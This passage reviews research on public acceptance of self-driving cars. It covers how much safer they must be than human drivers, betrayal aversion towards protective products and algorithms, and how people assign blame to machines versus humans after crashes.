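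Across that study, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Participants would have been passengers in both cases, so losing personal control can't account for the 11-point gap. Shariff and colleagues attribute it to algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs at least as well. Passengers may also feel they have some influence over a human driver, whom they can ask to slow down. A few people strongly favoured the self-driving car. In the second survey, 19 participants would have ridden in one that ranked at the very bottom for safety, while only one would have accepted a human driver with that ranking.

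Some evidence suggests that giving up control of the car also matters. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers did. Someone on foot has no control of a car to give up and already depends on how well strangers drive. The same paper criticises researchers for nearly always asking how risky the machines seem and rarely asking how risky other drivers seem.

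### Where "four to five times" comes from

The best-known estimate of how much safer a machine must be comes from a survey in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019). Half of the 499 participants judged traffic risks from human-driven vehicles, and the other half judged risks from self-driving ones. Insurance Journal's *How Safe Must Driverless Vehicles Be to Be Accepted?* describes the participants as a convenience sample of residents of Tianjin, a large city in northern China. The risks ranged from 1 death per 1,000 people a year to 1 per 10 million. For each risk, participants chose "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept", rather than giving a number of their own. The acceptance rate is the share who chose either of the last two.

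The team then fitted a curve to each group's answers, where Y is the acceptance rate, X is the yearly risk of death and ln is the natural logarithm:

human-driven: Y = −0.079 ln X − 0.535

self-driving: Y = −0.072 ln X − 0.539

In a logarithmic curve, every tenfold cut in risk adds the same amount to acceptance, here about 18 percentage points for human-driven vehicles and 17 for self-driving ones. To compare the two, one picks an acceptance rate and works backwards to the risk. For half of the participants to accept the risk, Y must be 0.5:

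human-driven: ln X = −(0.5 + 0.535) ÷ 0.079 ≈ −13.1, or about 2 deaths per million people a year

self-driving: ln X = −(0.5 + 0.539) ÷ 0.072 ≈ −14.4, or about 0.5 deaths per million people a year

The ratio between the two risks is 4.3 with unrounded coefficients. It ranges from 3.3 where 30% accept the risk to 6.4 where 80% do, and the average over six acceptance rates is 4.7. This is the source of "four to five times as safe".

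The same curves can also be described as showing a much smaller difference. At a risk of 2 deaths per million, about 50% of people accepted human-driven vehicles and about 40% accepted self-driving ones. This modest gap in acceptance corresponds to a large multiple in risk because acceptance rises slowly as risk falls. The risk of self-driving vehicles would have to fall roughly fourfold for acceptance to rise by those ten percentage points.

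The figures for the two highest acceptance levels, 70% and 80%, are also extrapolated. According to the curve, 80% of people would accept self-driving vehicles at a risk of about 1 in 130 million, but the safest case anyone judged was 1 in 10 million. Without those two levels, the average ratio falls from 4.7 to just over 4, which is still within the estimated range, at its lower end.

Liu and colleagues sorted the results into three levels, using a scheme from industrial safety that resembles the British regulator's limits for workers and the public. Under their scheme, a self-driving vehicle no safer than human drivers is unacceptable, and one four to five times as safe, which would prevent 75 to 80% of road deaths, is tolerable. The scheme does not clearly classify a vehicle that is twice as safe. To be broadly acceptable, a vehicle would have to be about a hundred times safer than current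 traffic, or about as safe as trains and airliners.

The hundredfold figure comes from comparing participants' answers with actual traffic deaths. Worldwide, about 17.4 people in 100,000 die in traffic each year, roughly 350 times the risk that half of the participants would accept from self-driving vehicles. Very little of this gap is specific to machines, because participants also rejected the current risk of human driving. Half of them would accept only about 2 deaths per million from human-driven vehicles, while the World Health Organization's estimate for China was 188 per million, about 90 times as high. Yet people in China keep driving. Either cars are useful enough that people put up with a risk they dislike, or they can't translate their feelings about danger into such small numbers.

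Few people have a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in ten million. A participant might accept the lower half of whatever list of risks the researchers supplied, and the curve would partly reflect their choice of list. This problem is worse for the hundredfold figure than for the comparison between human and machine, because both groups judged the same risks.

### Less trust at equal safety

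*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent, 2020) reports a similar finding from South Korea. The answers 549 people gave to similar questions implied that self-driving vehicles should be 5.5 times as safe in terms of deaths. The average ratio was lower for injuries, at 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for crashes that only damage property, at 3.5 in both countries.

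Three smaller studies looked for the reason. In the first, 292 Chinese students imagined riding either in a taxi whose driver had the safety record of the average human driver or in a self-driving car with the same record. They rated their fear and dread, their trust in the driving and how acceptable they found the risk. A second study repeated this with 273 South Korean students and also asked how willing they were to ride. In the third, 120 other South Koreans considered a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe as the average driver. The table shows the South Korean averages on ten-point scales, adjusted for age, gender and driving experience or licence.

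| Rating (1 = very low, 10 = very high) | Human-driven taxi | Self-driving taxi, equally safe | Self-driving taxi, five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and dread | 3.45 | 6.44 | 5.36 |
| Trust in the driving | 6.19 | 5.14 | 6.02 |
| Acceptability of the risk | 4.57 | 4.01 | 4.61 |
| Willingness to ride | 6.12 | 4.64 | 5.58 |

Fear showed by far the largest difference, but distrust better explained why people found the machine's risk less acceptable. The team used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through a third factor. Among the Chinese students, trust was 1.00 point lower for the machine, and each point of trust was associated with 0.47 points of acceptability. Lower trust therefore accounted for about 0.47 points of the total gap of 0.73, or nearly two thirds. The effect through fear was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The South Korean students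 showed the same pattern for acceptability, but fear explained much more of their reluctance to get into the taxi than distrust did.

The team did not vary trust experimentally, so this analysis can't establish that distrust was the cause. The trust ratings are also ambiguous. Participants rated how far they trusted the taxi's driving performance, and a low rating may mean that they didn't believe the stated safety record. In that case, they thought the taxi was more dangerous than the researchers had told them and were not holding two equal risks to different standards. Good evidence of the taxi's safety might then change their minds.

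Participants found the safer taxi's risk as acceptable as the human driver's, which Liu, Wang and Vincent took as confirmation that people want machines to be four to five times as safe. The result supports that claim less strongly than it appears to. At equal safety, acceptability differed by just over half a point on a ten-point scale, and a taxi two or three times as safe, which the team did not test, might also have closed that gap.

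### Newer surveys and cities with robotaxis

British surveys suggest that much smaller improvements would satisfy many people. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports on a survey of a representative sample of 1,000 people, which the research consultancy DG Cities ran in December 2024. Only 3.7% said they would use an automated vehicle that was slightly less safe than a "competent and careful" human driver. The share rose to 36.8% if it was equally safe, 56.5% if it was slightly safer and about 75% if it was much safer.

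The comparison with a careful and competent human driver comes from a British Act of 2024, which requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as such a driver, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026). This is presumably a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, but nobody has specified how much higher. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, who studied public views of the standard for the department, note that it lacks a clear definition and that people don't understand it well.

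The same research programme also asked about the country's roads as a whole. According to TransportXtra's *Public has safety concerns over advanced driver assistance systems*, support for widespread adoption rose from under half to nearly three quarters if serious injuries and deaths fell by just 5%. That is a national total, so how safe each automated car must be depends on how much of the driving such cars do. If they did a tenth of it, they would have to be twice as safe as the drivers they replaced to reduce the total by 5%. If they did half, they would need only 10% fewer serious casualties. Both requirements are far below four to five times as safe.

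Differences in the questions probably explain at least part of why the British seemed so much more relaxed than the residents of Tianjin or the Americans in Shariff and colleagues' surveys. A slider that runs up to "all accidents eliminated" encourages high answers, and "slightly safer" sounds more reassuring than a death rate. Participants may also have underestimated how dangerous the roads already are. When DG Cities asked how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023, the average guess was 11,402, while the official figure was 29,711.

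Almost all of these answers are predictions by people who have never been in a driverless car. Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% of residents had recently used a driverless taxi, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 people there between February and May 2026 and found widespread doubt about the taxis' safety. AAA's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 74% of American drivers had heard of robotaxis in 2025 and 53% would not choose to ride in one.

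Living near robotaxis may make people slightly less worried about them. In a poll of American women that InsideEVs covered, 56% of those in Waymo's service areas were more worried about the safety of the technology than about harassment or assault by a human driver, compared with 69% elsewhere. The difference may have other causes, because the cities where Waymo launched are not typical of the country. Growing familiarity has not reassured Americans in general. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation* found that between 2019 and 2025 drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains and less comfortable with robotaxis. Passengers control neither, which also suggests that loss of control explains only part of the resistance to robotaxis.

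Riding in a self-driving car could change people's minds more than living near one. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026), a survey in 17 countries about cars that drive themselves but sometimes hand control back, says that acceptance may shift substantially once drivers have used them on real roads. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of passengers who quickly go from nervous to comfortable and then trust the car too much. If those anecdotes are typical, people's current answers about how many times safer the cars must be are a poor guide to what they will accept later.

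### What waiting costs

A high safety standard can lead to avoidable deaths if people keep driving until a machine meets it. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) puts American road deaths at about 115 a day, or 42,000 a year. Suppose that a car twice as safe as human drivers is ready now, and that regulators can either allow it or wait until it is four times as safe. The table shows yearly deaths under each policy, assuming for simplicity that deaths fall in proportion to the share of driving that the machines take over.

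| Share of driving done by machines | Car held back | Car twice as safe | Car four times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42,000 | 39,900 | 38,850 |
| 100% | 42,000 | 21,000 | 10,500 |

If the cars would have done a tenth of the driving, each year of delay leads to 2,100 additional deaths, and a five-year delay leads to 10,500. If they would have done all of it, each year of delay leads to 21,000. Replacing human drivers with cars that are twice as safe also saves twice as many people as then improving those cars until they are four times as safe as human drivers.

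Real robotaxis may already be in this gap. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's figure of 68% fewer crashes would mean Waymo's cars are about three times as safe as human drivers.

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made a much more detailed calculation of the same kind. According to Shariff and colleagues, Kalra and Groves estimated that releasing cars only 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting for near-perfect ones, would save hundreds of thousands of additional lives over 30 years. Part of the gain comes from the data that cars collect on the road, which engineers need to improve them.

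Liu, Wang and Vincent object that early release could backfire, because cars only slightly safer than human drivers would still kill many people, and the public might turn against the technology. Suppose, in the example above, that early release saves 2,100 lives a year for five years, but public anger then halves the use of the fourfold-safer car, from a tenth of all driving to a twentieth. The country would lose 1,575 lives a year that the better car could have saved, which would cancel the early gain in less than seven years. Nobody knows whether a backlash would be that large or last that long, but the objection is a serious one because it, too, is about saving lives.

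Some reasons for wanting a wide margin don't depend on public opinion. Koopman (2023), in *The case for AVs being 10 to 100 times*, points out that a single defect can affect an entire fleet, and that fatal crashes are too rare for a company to confirm a car's death rate on the road before releasing it. Shariff and colleagues add that it could take billions of miles to detect a small improvement over human drivers. The calculation above assumes that regulators know the car is twice as safe. If it is actually 20% more dangerous than a human driver, letting it do a tenth of all driving would add 840 deaths a year, and it could take a long time for anyone to notice. A regulator who insists on a fourfold margin may be guarding against that mistake.

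## Betrayal: harm from something meant to protect

Many people consider a death worse when something bought for protection causes it. Researchers call this extra dislike betrayal aversion. Estimates of how many lives self-driving cars would save leave it out, because they count every death equally. Betrayal aversion could make people judge a protective machine more harshly than its safety record warrants, but most of the evidence comes from studies of airbags, vaccines and games played for money.

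### Two cars and an airbag

In 2003 the decision researchers Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, the driver of the first car had a 2% chance of dying. The driver of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag would come out with enough force to kill someone who would otherwise have survived. For every 10,000 drivers in serious accidents, the expected deaths are:

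first car: 10,000 × 2% = 200

second car: 10,000 × 1% + 10,000 × 0.01% = 100 + 1 = 101

In *A Jagged Little Pill* (Kormylo, 2023), only 32.6% of participants chose the second car, even though it is almost twice as safe. The rest accepted 100 more deaths from the impact to avoid one death from the airbag. To make that choice consistently, a person would have to think that dying from the airbag is more than 100 times as bad as dying from the impact.

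People picked the lower risk when the choice was between 2% and 1.01%, with no mention of a dangerous airbag, so confusion about the numbers doesn't explain the result. Koehler and Gershoff found similar reactions to smoke alarms and vaccines.

Betrayal may not entirely explain the result. An exploding airbag causes a death, whereas a weak airbag only fails to prevent one, and people often mind harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act. Some parents, for example, refuse a vaccine that is less dangerous than the disease. One critic pointed out that people accept anaesthesia despite its risks. This suggests that people do not generally react to medical treatment as these participants reacted to the airbag.

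*Safety First?* (Gershoff and Koehler, 2011) examines five influences on betrayal aversion. The aversion was weaker when the product failed to act instead of causing the harm directly, when participants saw positive images, when a graphic showed the size of the risks, and when participants chose for another person. It was also linked to how intuitively a person tends to think. Gershoff and Koehler argue that people choose the safer product more often when something dampens their emotional reaction to the possible betrayal.

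On a chart with one dot for each of 10,000 drivers, a single dot would represent a death caused by the airbag. If people had concluded that a death from an airbag is 100 times worse, seeing that dot should not change their minds. Many of them probably reacted to the idea of an airbag that kills without considering how rarely it would happen.

### When the protector is a person

Koehler and Gershoff also studied people who harm those they have a duty to protect. In one comparison, participants saw treason by a military officer as a greater betrayal than treason by an orchestra conductor (described in Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015, *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*). In another, people thought a day-care worker who abused a child deserved a harsher punishment than a janitor who did the same (described in Kormylo).

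These judgements concern blame and punishment, while the airbag choice measures risk tolerance. They are also easier to defend than the airbag choice. An officer can usually do a country more damage than a conductor can, and parents can't go to work unless they trust the people who look after their children. A court that punishes the day-care worker more severely may be protecting that trust, whereas drivers who reject the safer airbag mainly endanger themselves.

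### How common the reaction is

Economists usually study betrayal with a trust game. One player, the investor, can end the game with $10 for each player or trust a second player, who then either splits the proceeds evenly or takes a larger share at the investor's expense. In another version, a random draw replaces the second player's decision, with the same odds and payoffs. In both versions, researchers ask how likely an even split must be before the investor will take the risk. An investor who requires better odds from a person than from a random draw is averse to betrayal as well as to losing money.

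In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) ran such games in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and found that people were less willing to take risks when another person, rather than chance, decided the outcome. But individuals differed widely. When Aimone and colleagues had 56 American students play both versions, 25 were betrayal-averse, requiring on average a 65% chance of fair treatment from a person but only a 41% chance from the random draw. Thirteen required the same odds from both, and 18 required better odds from the draw.

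Across the whole group, the gap was only about four percentage points. The difference between 25 and 18 people could easily be due to chance, and some students on both sides may have answered inconsistently. Betrayal aversion may therefore be strong in some people and absent in many others.

A larger experiment on vaccines also found betrayal aversion in a minority of people. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) reports a survey of 888 US residents in March 2021, during the first months of COVID-19 vaccination. Over a third were betrayal-averse. The possibility of betrayal reduced vaccine acceptance by 8% to 26%, depending on who was responsible, with the largest declines when it was scientists or the government. A persuasive message that otherwise worked did not reduce betrayal aversion, so people who fear betrayal may need something other than more encouragement to get vaccinated.

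### Is the reaction a mistake?

Cass Sunstein, who also doubted that voluntariness matters in itself, considers the airbag choice a mistake. In 2005 he argued that people follow a simple moral rule of punishing betrayals of trust and not rewarding them. The rule usually works well. A family whose babysitter steals from them loses money and may also find it hard to trust the next babysitter, so the theft does more damage than the same theft by a burglar. But an airbag is a product, and Sunstein thinks people should choose it if and only if it reduces their total risk.

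In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, Koehler and Gershoff (2005) replied that a death caused by an airbag also does wider damage. The victim's family and friends may lose trust in carmakers and safety agencies and feel more vulnerable. In the 2003 experiments, people's negative emotions about an exploding airbag were linked to a sense that the social order was breaking down. Koehler and Gershoff thought some sacrifice to avoid betrayal could be reasonable, but they did not defend unlimited sacrifice.

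Sunstein replied that buyers who double their own risk of death to preserve other people's trust would have to be perfectly altruistic. He also argued that the defence is circular, because betrayals have these wider consequences only if people are already averse to them.

Sunstein's charge of circularity is weaker than he suggests. Fear and distrust make people's lives worse even if they come from a reaction people would be better off without, so a regulator may have reason to prevent them. An unexpected death from an airbag can also be evidence that the manufacturer was careless, which is a good reason to trust the company less.

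Still, Sunstein has the better case on the choice between the two cars. Participants knew both risks exactly, so a death from the airbag would not have revealed anything new about its safety. It is also very hard to believe that such a death would do enough wider damage to outweigh 99 additional deaths, which would leave grieving families too.

A moral rule is a less certain explanation for the mistake. Sunstein proposed testing moral judgement more purely by having people buy safety devices for friends or relatives, and he expected much the same results. When Gershoff and Koehler later had participants choose for another person, betrayal aversion was weaker. A moral rule should apply at least as strongly when someone else's life is at stake, so the reaction is probably in part fear for oneself.

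Betrayal aversion can be useful between people. *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* describes laboratory groups that cooperated more and earned more when they included betrayal-averse members. Aimone and colleagues suggest that this is because people betray others more readily when they know the betrayal will cause no emotional harm. Fear of customers' anger might restrain a carmaker in the same way. Boycotting a company that hid a lethal defect gives other companies a reason to be honest, but they have a reason to conceal risks if customers reject a safer airbag because its maker disclosed a tiny one.

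### Do people feel betrayed by algorithms?

People react to airbags as if a device without intentions could betray them. In the trust games, however, people minded a bad outcome less when it came from a random draw than when another person chose it. An AI system could provoke either reaction, because it is a product that appears to make decisions.

Kormylo tested this with an investment game. The 275 participants, recruited online, played 40 rounds for real money and could invest for themselves or use an adviser in each round. The adviser was an algorithm for some participants and, for others, a business student who appeared on video in professional dress. Both advisers used the same formula, which in a pilot had earned 65% more than volunteers' own decisions.

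After ten rounds, one group learned that the adviser might sometimes deliberately invest too much, out of self-interest. A second group learned that the adviser might make an accidental error, and a third received no warning. The table shows how often participants used the adviser in the remaining 30 rounds.

| Warning | Human adviser | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 40.6% |
| Accidental error | 45.2% | 48.9% |
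| Self-interested decision | 29.1% | 46.2% |

The warning about self-interest reduced use of the human adviser by 16 percentage points but not use of the algorithm. The warning about accidental errors had no such effect, so a general fear of bad advice probably doesn't explain the drop. Avoiding the human adviser also lowered participants' earnings by about a fifth relative to the comparison group, although the estimate is imprecise.

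A second experiment with 123 students found the same pattern. There was a 12-point fall for the human adviser, though it was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and no fall for the algorithm. *Till Tech Do Us Part*, the journal version of the research, also concludes that people showed no betrayal aversion towards the algorithm.

The student and the algorithm were not perfectly matched in the test. Participants met the student on video, so they had at least begun to form a relationship with him. The warning also makes more sense for a person. A student who deliberately invests too much seems selfish, but an algorithm that does so may just seem badly designed. Participants may have been unable to see the algorithm's behavior as betrayal, rather than more willing to forgive it. Their answers afterwards fit this explanation, since the warning made them much more worried about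 betrayal by the student but not by the algorithm.

*Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, 2025) avoided some of these problems by using a trust game in which the second player was either a human or a machine that reproduced human choices with the same probabilities. Participants trusted the human less, even after the analysis accounted for their beliefs about others' behaviour and their attitudes to uncertain odds. Facial-expression software also detected more anger towards human partners while participants were deciding.

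Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports that people were less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew an AI was deciding on another person's behalf. The games did not test betrayal aversion, and they still involved a human partner. Participants may have resented a partner who let a machine deal with them, or expected the machine to cooperate less. People can fear betrayal by a machine less than betrayal by a person and still distrust the machine for other reasons.

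### From advisers to drivers and guardians

The direct tests of betrayal aversion toward algorithms involve money, and Kormylo cautions that algorithms might still provoke it where physical safety is at stake. Betrayal aversion toward AI systems that drive people or watch over them is therefore inferred from research on airbags and vaccines.

If the inference is right, consent and betrayal can have opposite effects on how harshly people judge a harm. A passenger who orders a driverless taxi has accepted some risk, which should make people more tolerant if the taxi crashes. But the passenger also relied on the taxi for a safe journey, and a pedestrian it hits did not. Betrayal aversion would make the passenger's death seem worse than the pedestrian's, even though only the passenger chose the ride.

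How a company sells its system probably matters too. People don't rely on an email-drafting program for their safety, but a company that sells a monitor for elderly people living alone, or a chatbot as a trusted companion for teenagers, invites customers to depend on its product for protection. Some lawsuits over chatbots involve this kind of reliance. The 2011 experiments suggest that the type of failure would also matter. People would probably find it harder to accept a monitor that tells an injured woman not to call an ambulance than one that misses her fall, because the first makes her situation worse while the second fails to help.

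People may also feel betrayed by the company behind the machine. Kormylo's algorithm had no visible owner, whereas a commercial assistant comes from a company that may profit from steering users towards certain products. In the vaccine experiment, the size of the effect depended on who was responsible. Customers who would not be bothered by an algorithm's bad advice might feel betrayed if they learned that the company had designed it to give that advice.

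A direct test could repeat the airbag choice with a car that steers itself in emergencies. One group would choose between two cars. In the first, 2% of drivers would die in serious accidents. In the second, the steering system would reduce this to 1% but kill another 0.01% by swerving into a wall. A second group would face the same figures with a human chauffeur at the wheel. The first group's choices would show whether the aversion extends to AI drivers, and comparing the two groups would show whether people mind betrayal by a machine more or less than betrayal by a person.

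## Blame for accidents: people judged by intention, machines by outcome

Most road accidents involve no betrayal, and the driver rarely means harm, but people still blame someone. In several experiments, they blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same crash. One explanation is that people excuse each other for unintended harm but judge a machine mainly by the harm it did. Natural disasters are a useful comparison because a storm has no intentions and nobody can hold it responsible.

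### The same damage from nature and from people

In four experiments reported in *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014), participants judged the same damage, such as the number of birds killed by an oil spill, more negatively when people had caused it than when nature had. They also judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power after reading identical information about the risks. In a statistical analysis, the feelings a situation aroused accounted for the whole difference in how bad the outcomes seemed.

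Siegrist and Sütterlin call this reaction a bias, which is fair if only the number of dead birds matters. But people can infer from a tanker spill, unlike from oil seeping out of the seabed, that someone was probably careless and that it may happen again. Participants who rated human-caused damage as worse may have been counting such facts as part of the outcome.

Many crash experiments find that people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver. They would blame it less if they saw it as something between a natural force and a person, but it is hard to say where a machine belongs in this comparison. *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature* notes that people decide whether something is natural mainly by whether humans intervened in it. By that standard, a self-driving car is as artificial as a tanker, and people should resent its crashes more than they resent a rockfall,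 even though the car has no more ill will than the rocks do.

### A model of harm and intention

In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) used a statistical model to try to explain differences in how people judge humans and machines. They gave dozens of short cases to 5,904 people in the United States, who read about either a human or a machine doing the same thing. Between 150 and 200 people judged each version, and in most cases they rated how harmful, intentional and wrong the action was.

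The team converted the ratings to scales from 0 to 1. On the wrongness scale, 0 means extremely right, 0.5 is neutral and 1 means extremely wrong. From more than 27,000 responses, they estimated one formula for judgements of people and another for judgements of machines:

people: wrongness = starting level + 0.182 × harm − 0.163 × intention + 0.513 × harm × intention

machines: wrongness = starting level + 0.345 × harm − 0.168 × intention + 0.303 × harm × intention

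The last term is zero if either harm or intention is zero, and largest when a very harmful act looks fully deliberate. The minus sign before intention means that a harmless act seems less wrong if someone did it on purpose, much as people give more credit for kindness than for a lucky accident.

Together, the terms that contain harm add 0.182 + 0.513 × intention to the wrongness of a human's act for each unit of harm, and 0.345 + 0.303 × intention to the wrongness of a machine's. If an act looks completely unintended, harm counts almost twice as much against a machine as against a human. The two weights are equal when intention is about 0.78, and for acts that look more intentional than that, harm counts more against a human.

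One of the accidents closely resembles Chu and colleagues' supermarket crash, except that the vehicle swerves to avoid a falling tree and the pedestrian survives with serious injuries. Participants judged the driverless car's action more harmful and less morally right than the human driver's. They were also less likely to say they would have done the same, and saw slightly more intention in the car. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people treat an accident as misfortune when a human is driving and as an error when a machine is.

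In a case that looks more deliberate, a family's cleaner, either a person or a robot, cleans the bathroom floor with an old national flag and then throws it away. Participants saw strong intention in the human cleaner. They also judged the human's action to be more wrong than the robot's and liked the human less. A person presumably recognizes the flag and may be making a point, whereas a robot may have detected only a piece of cloth.

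The formulas can reproduce both results. Using invented ratings, the table shows how much a harm of 0.6 adds to the wrongness of the act in each case.

| Case | Intention seen in the human | Intention seen in the machine | Wrongness added, human | Wrongness added, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash after a falling tree | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Flag used to clean a floor | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

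If people saw as much intention in the robot as in the human cleaner, the robot's figure would rise to 0.37 and the gap would nearly disappear. In this example, people are lenient towards the robot almost entirely because they don't think it acted intentionally. In the crash, they see equally little intention in both drivers but excuse the human more.

### How far the model supports the slogan

Outcomes mattered most in judgements of both people and machines, although Hidalgo sums up the finding in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* as "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." Harm alone explained more than 40% of the variation in judged wrongness for both, while intention alone explained at most 2%. Adding intention and its interaction with harm brought the figures to 48% for people and 43% for machines. Intention therefore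 mostly changed how much a bad outcome counted.

A machine's apparent intention does affect how people judge it, though less than a human's does. The combined term for machines is about three-fifths as large as the one for people. The article also describes intent as irrelevant to how people judge machines, which this result contradicts. The book more carefully calls the contrast between people and machines a simplification.

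Hidalgo and colleagues also acknowledge that their model relies on a "heroic assumption", meaning one that even the people who make it consider untrue. They use ratings of harm and intention to explain ratings of wrongness, but all three ratings change when a machine replaces a human. A participant who dislikes driverless cars might rate the same crash as both more harmful and more wrong, and that dislike would then appear in the model as a response to harm.

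A single rating of intention may also fail to measure what people care about. In another case, a politician or an algorithm responds to an approaching tsunami and can either save half the people for certain or take an even chance of saving everyone. When the gamble failed and many people died, participants judged the algorithm more harshly, although they thought both decisions were equally intentional. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people credited the politician with trying to save everyone but saw the algorithm as defective. If so, they excused the politician because of a motive that the intention rating did not measure.

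Some older evidence fits the idea that people want good results from machines. Hidalgo and colleagues describe an experiment in which a runaway train is about to kill four miners, and either a repairman or a repair robot can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. People blamed the repairman for diverting the train and the robot for not diverting it. But when Hidalgo's team repeated the experiment with 200 people, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

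### Who gets the blame for a crash

Peng Liu, who also led the Tianjin survey on acceptable risk, ran four experiments with Yong Du in which 1,045 participants judged crashes involving cars that drive themselves under human supervision. Either the automation or the human driver caused the crash. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the human driver, and thought the victim should receive more compensation when the automation caused the crash. As with the oil spill, the cause affected how bad the same outcome seemed. Participants judged the crash to be more severe when the automation caused it, whether the victim died or was only injured.

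Liu and Du suggest that crashes caused by automation provoke stronger negative feelings, which increase the blame. But Chu and colleagues found that participants blamed a machine more even though they felt almost equally bad about both crashes, so the extra blame must have at least one other cause.

The wording of the scenarios may be one reason people judged the automation more harshly. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) point out in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* that Liu and Du attributed the automation's crash to a "malfunction" and the human's to "inattentiveness". A malfunction suggests that someone built or maintained the car badly, whereas nearly every driver's attention wanders at times.

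Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, avoided this problem by describing the same mistakes for both kinds of driver. To test whether people would make allowances for difficult situations, they first had 198 people in Britain read six stories about either a human driver or a self-driving car. In one easy situation, the driver enters an empty roundabout and crashes into the middle of it. Participants blamed drivers more for mistakes in easy situations than in complex ones, and they blamed machines more than humans.

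A second study, with 317 people and five stories, added unfamiliar situations, which self-driving cars tend to struggle with. Participants again blamed the machine more, even though this difficulty might have made them more forgiving of it. Average blame for the two kinds of driver combined was about 73 out of 100 in easy situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones.

Although participants blamed the machine more overall, the difference was statistically significant in only two of the five stories and was inconclusive in easy situations. The type of situation affected blame much more clearly than the type of driver did, and a researcher who had chosen other stories might have found no difference between human and machine.

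### When people blame the human more

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues at Cardiff University show how much people's judgments depend on the scenario they read. In the first experiment, 206 British residents imagined being a passenger in six situations. Half read that the driver was an advanced computer system, and half that it was an experienced human. Both drivers were described as having "an impeccable safety record". Each situation had three endings: a near miss, a collision without injuries and a collision with injuries.

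Participants blamed the machine more in five of the six situations. In the sixth, which involved a pedestrian and a stopped bus, they clearly blamed the human more. Zhang and colleagues thought people expect a human driver to realise that passengers who have just got off a bus may cross the road. The other situations, such as a child running out between parked cars, gave little warning and depended more on quick reactions, which people expect from a machine.

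The team tested this idea with 200 more people. In one pair of stories, a pedestrian at the kerb either faces the road and looks both ways before stepping out, or faces away from it and steps backwards into the traffic. Participants blamed the human driver more when the warning signs were strong and the machine more when they were weak. The effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.032), but the team had predicted it. It suggests that people were not simply prejudiced against machines, since the same reasoning sometimes led them to blame the machine less.

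In 2026 Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues in the Cardiff group published three more experiments, on unusual manoeuvres, in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* In the first, they asked 129 people about a vehicle that crosses a broken white line, which British law allows if it is safe. In emergencies, such as a pedestrian suddenly stepping out, participants blamed a self-driving car more than a professional human driver. In calmer situations, such as overtaking a cyclist, there was no significant difference.

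The next experiment, with 152 people, replaced the broken line with double solid lines, which made the manoeuvre illegal. Participants now blamed the machine more than the human in calm situations as well as emergencies, with average ratings of 4.5 and 3.9 out of 10. Zhang and colleagues thought this might be because people see machines as rule-followers and find it especially objectionable when a machine breaks a rule.

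If that were the whole explanation, people would be lenient towards a machine that obeys the law. In the final experiment, 171 people read about vehicles that stayed in their lane, sometimes with bad results. Contrary to the team's prediction, participants still blamed the machine more than the human. They apparently objected to the outcome whichever choice the machine made, which fits the idea that people judge machines by outcomes.

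### Does a worse outcome count more against a machine?

If people judge machines mainly by outcomes, a worse outcome should increase blame for a machine more than for a human. The results of the Cardiff experiments conflict. In the 2023 experiments, participants blamed the machine more than the human after a collision but not after a near miss. In the second of these experiments, they tended to blame the human more after a near miss.

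This pattern did not appear in the 2026 experiments. When the manoeuvre was illegal, for example, average blame was 2.9 after a near miss and 5.5 after a collision, but the increase did not differ significantly between human and machine. The results may disagree because in 2023 each person saw every ending of the same story, which could have drawn attention to the outcome, while in 2026 each person saw only good endings or only bad ones.

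The severity of a collision seems to make little difference to how much more people blame machines than humans. Liu and Du found extra blame for automation after both injuries and deaths. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, an experiment with 396 people, likewise found that severity did not change how much blame people gave for crashes involving different types of vehicle, although they blamed the government more for severe ones. The evidence that people blame machines more for accidents is therefore stronger than the evidence that this extra blame grows with the damage.

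### Imagining a human at the wheel

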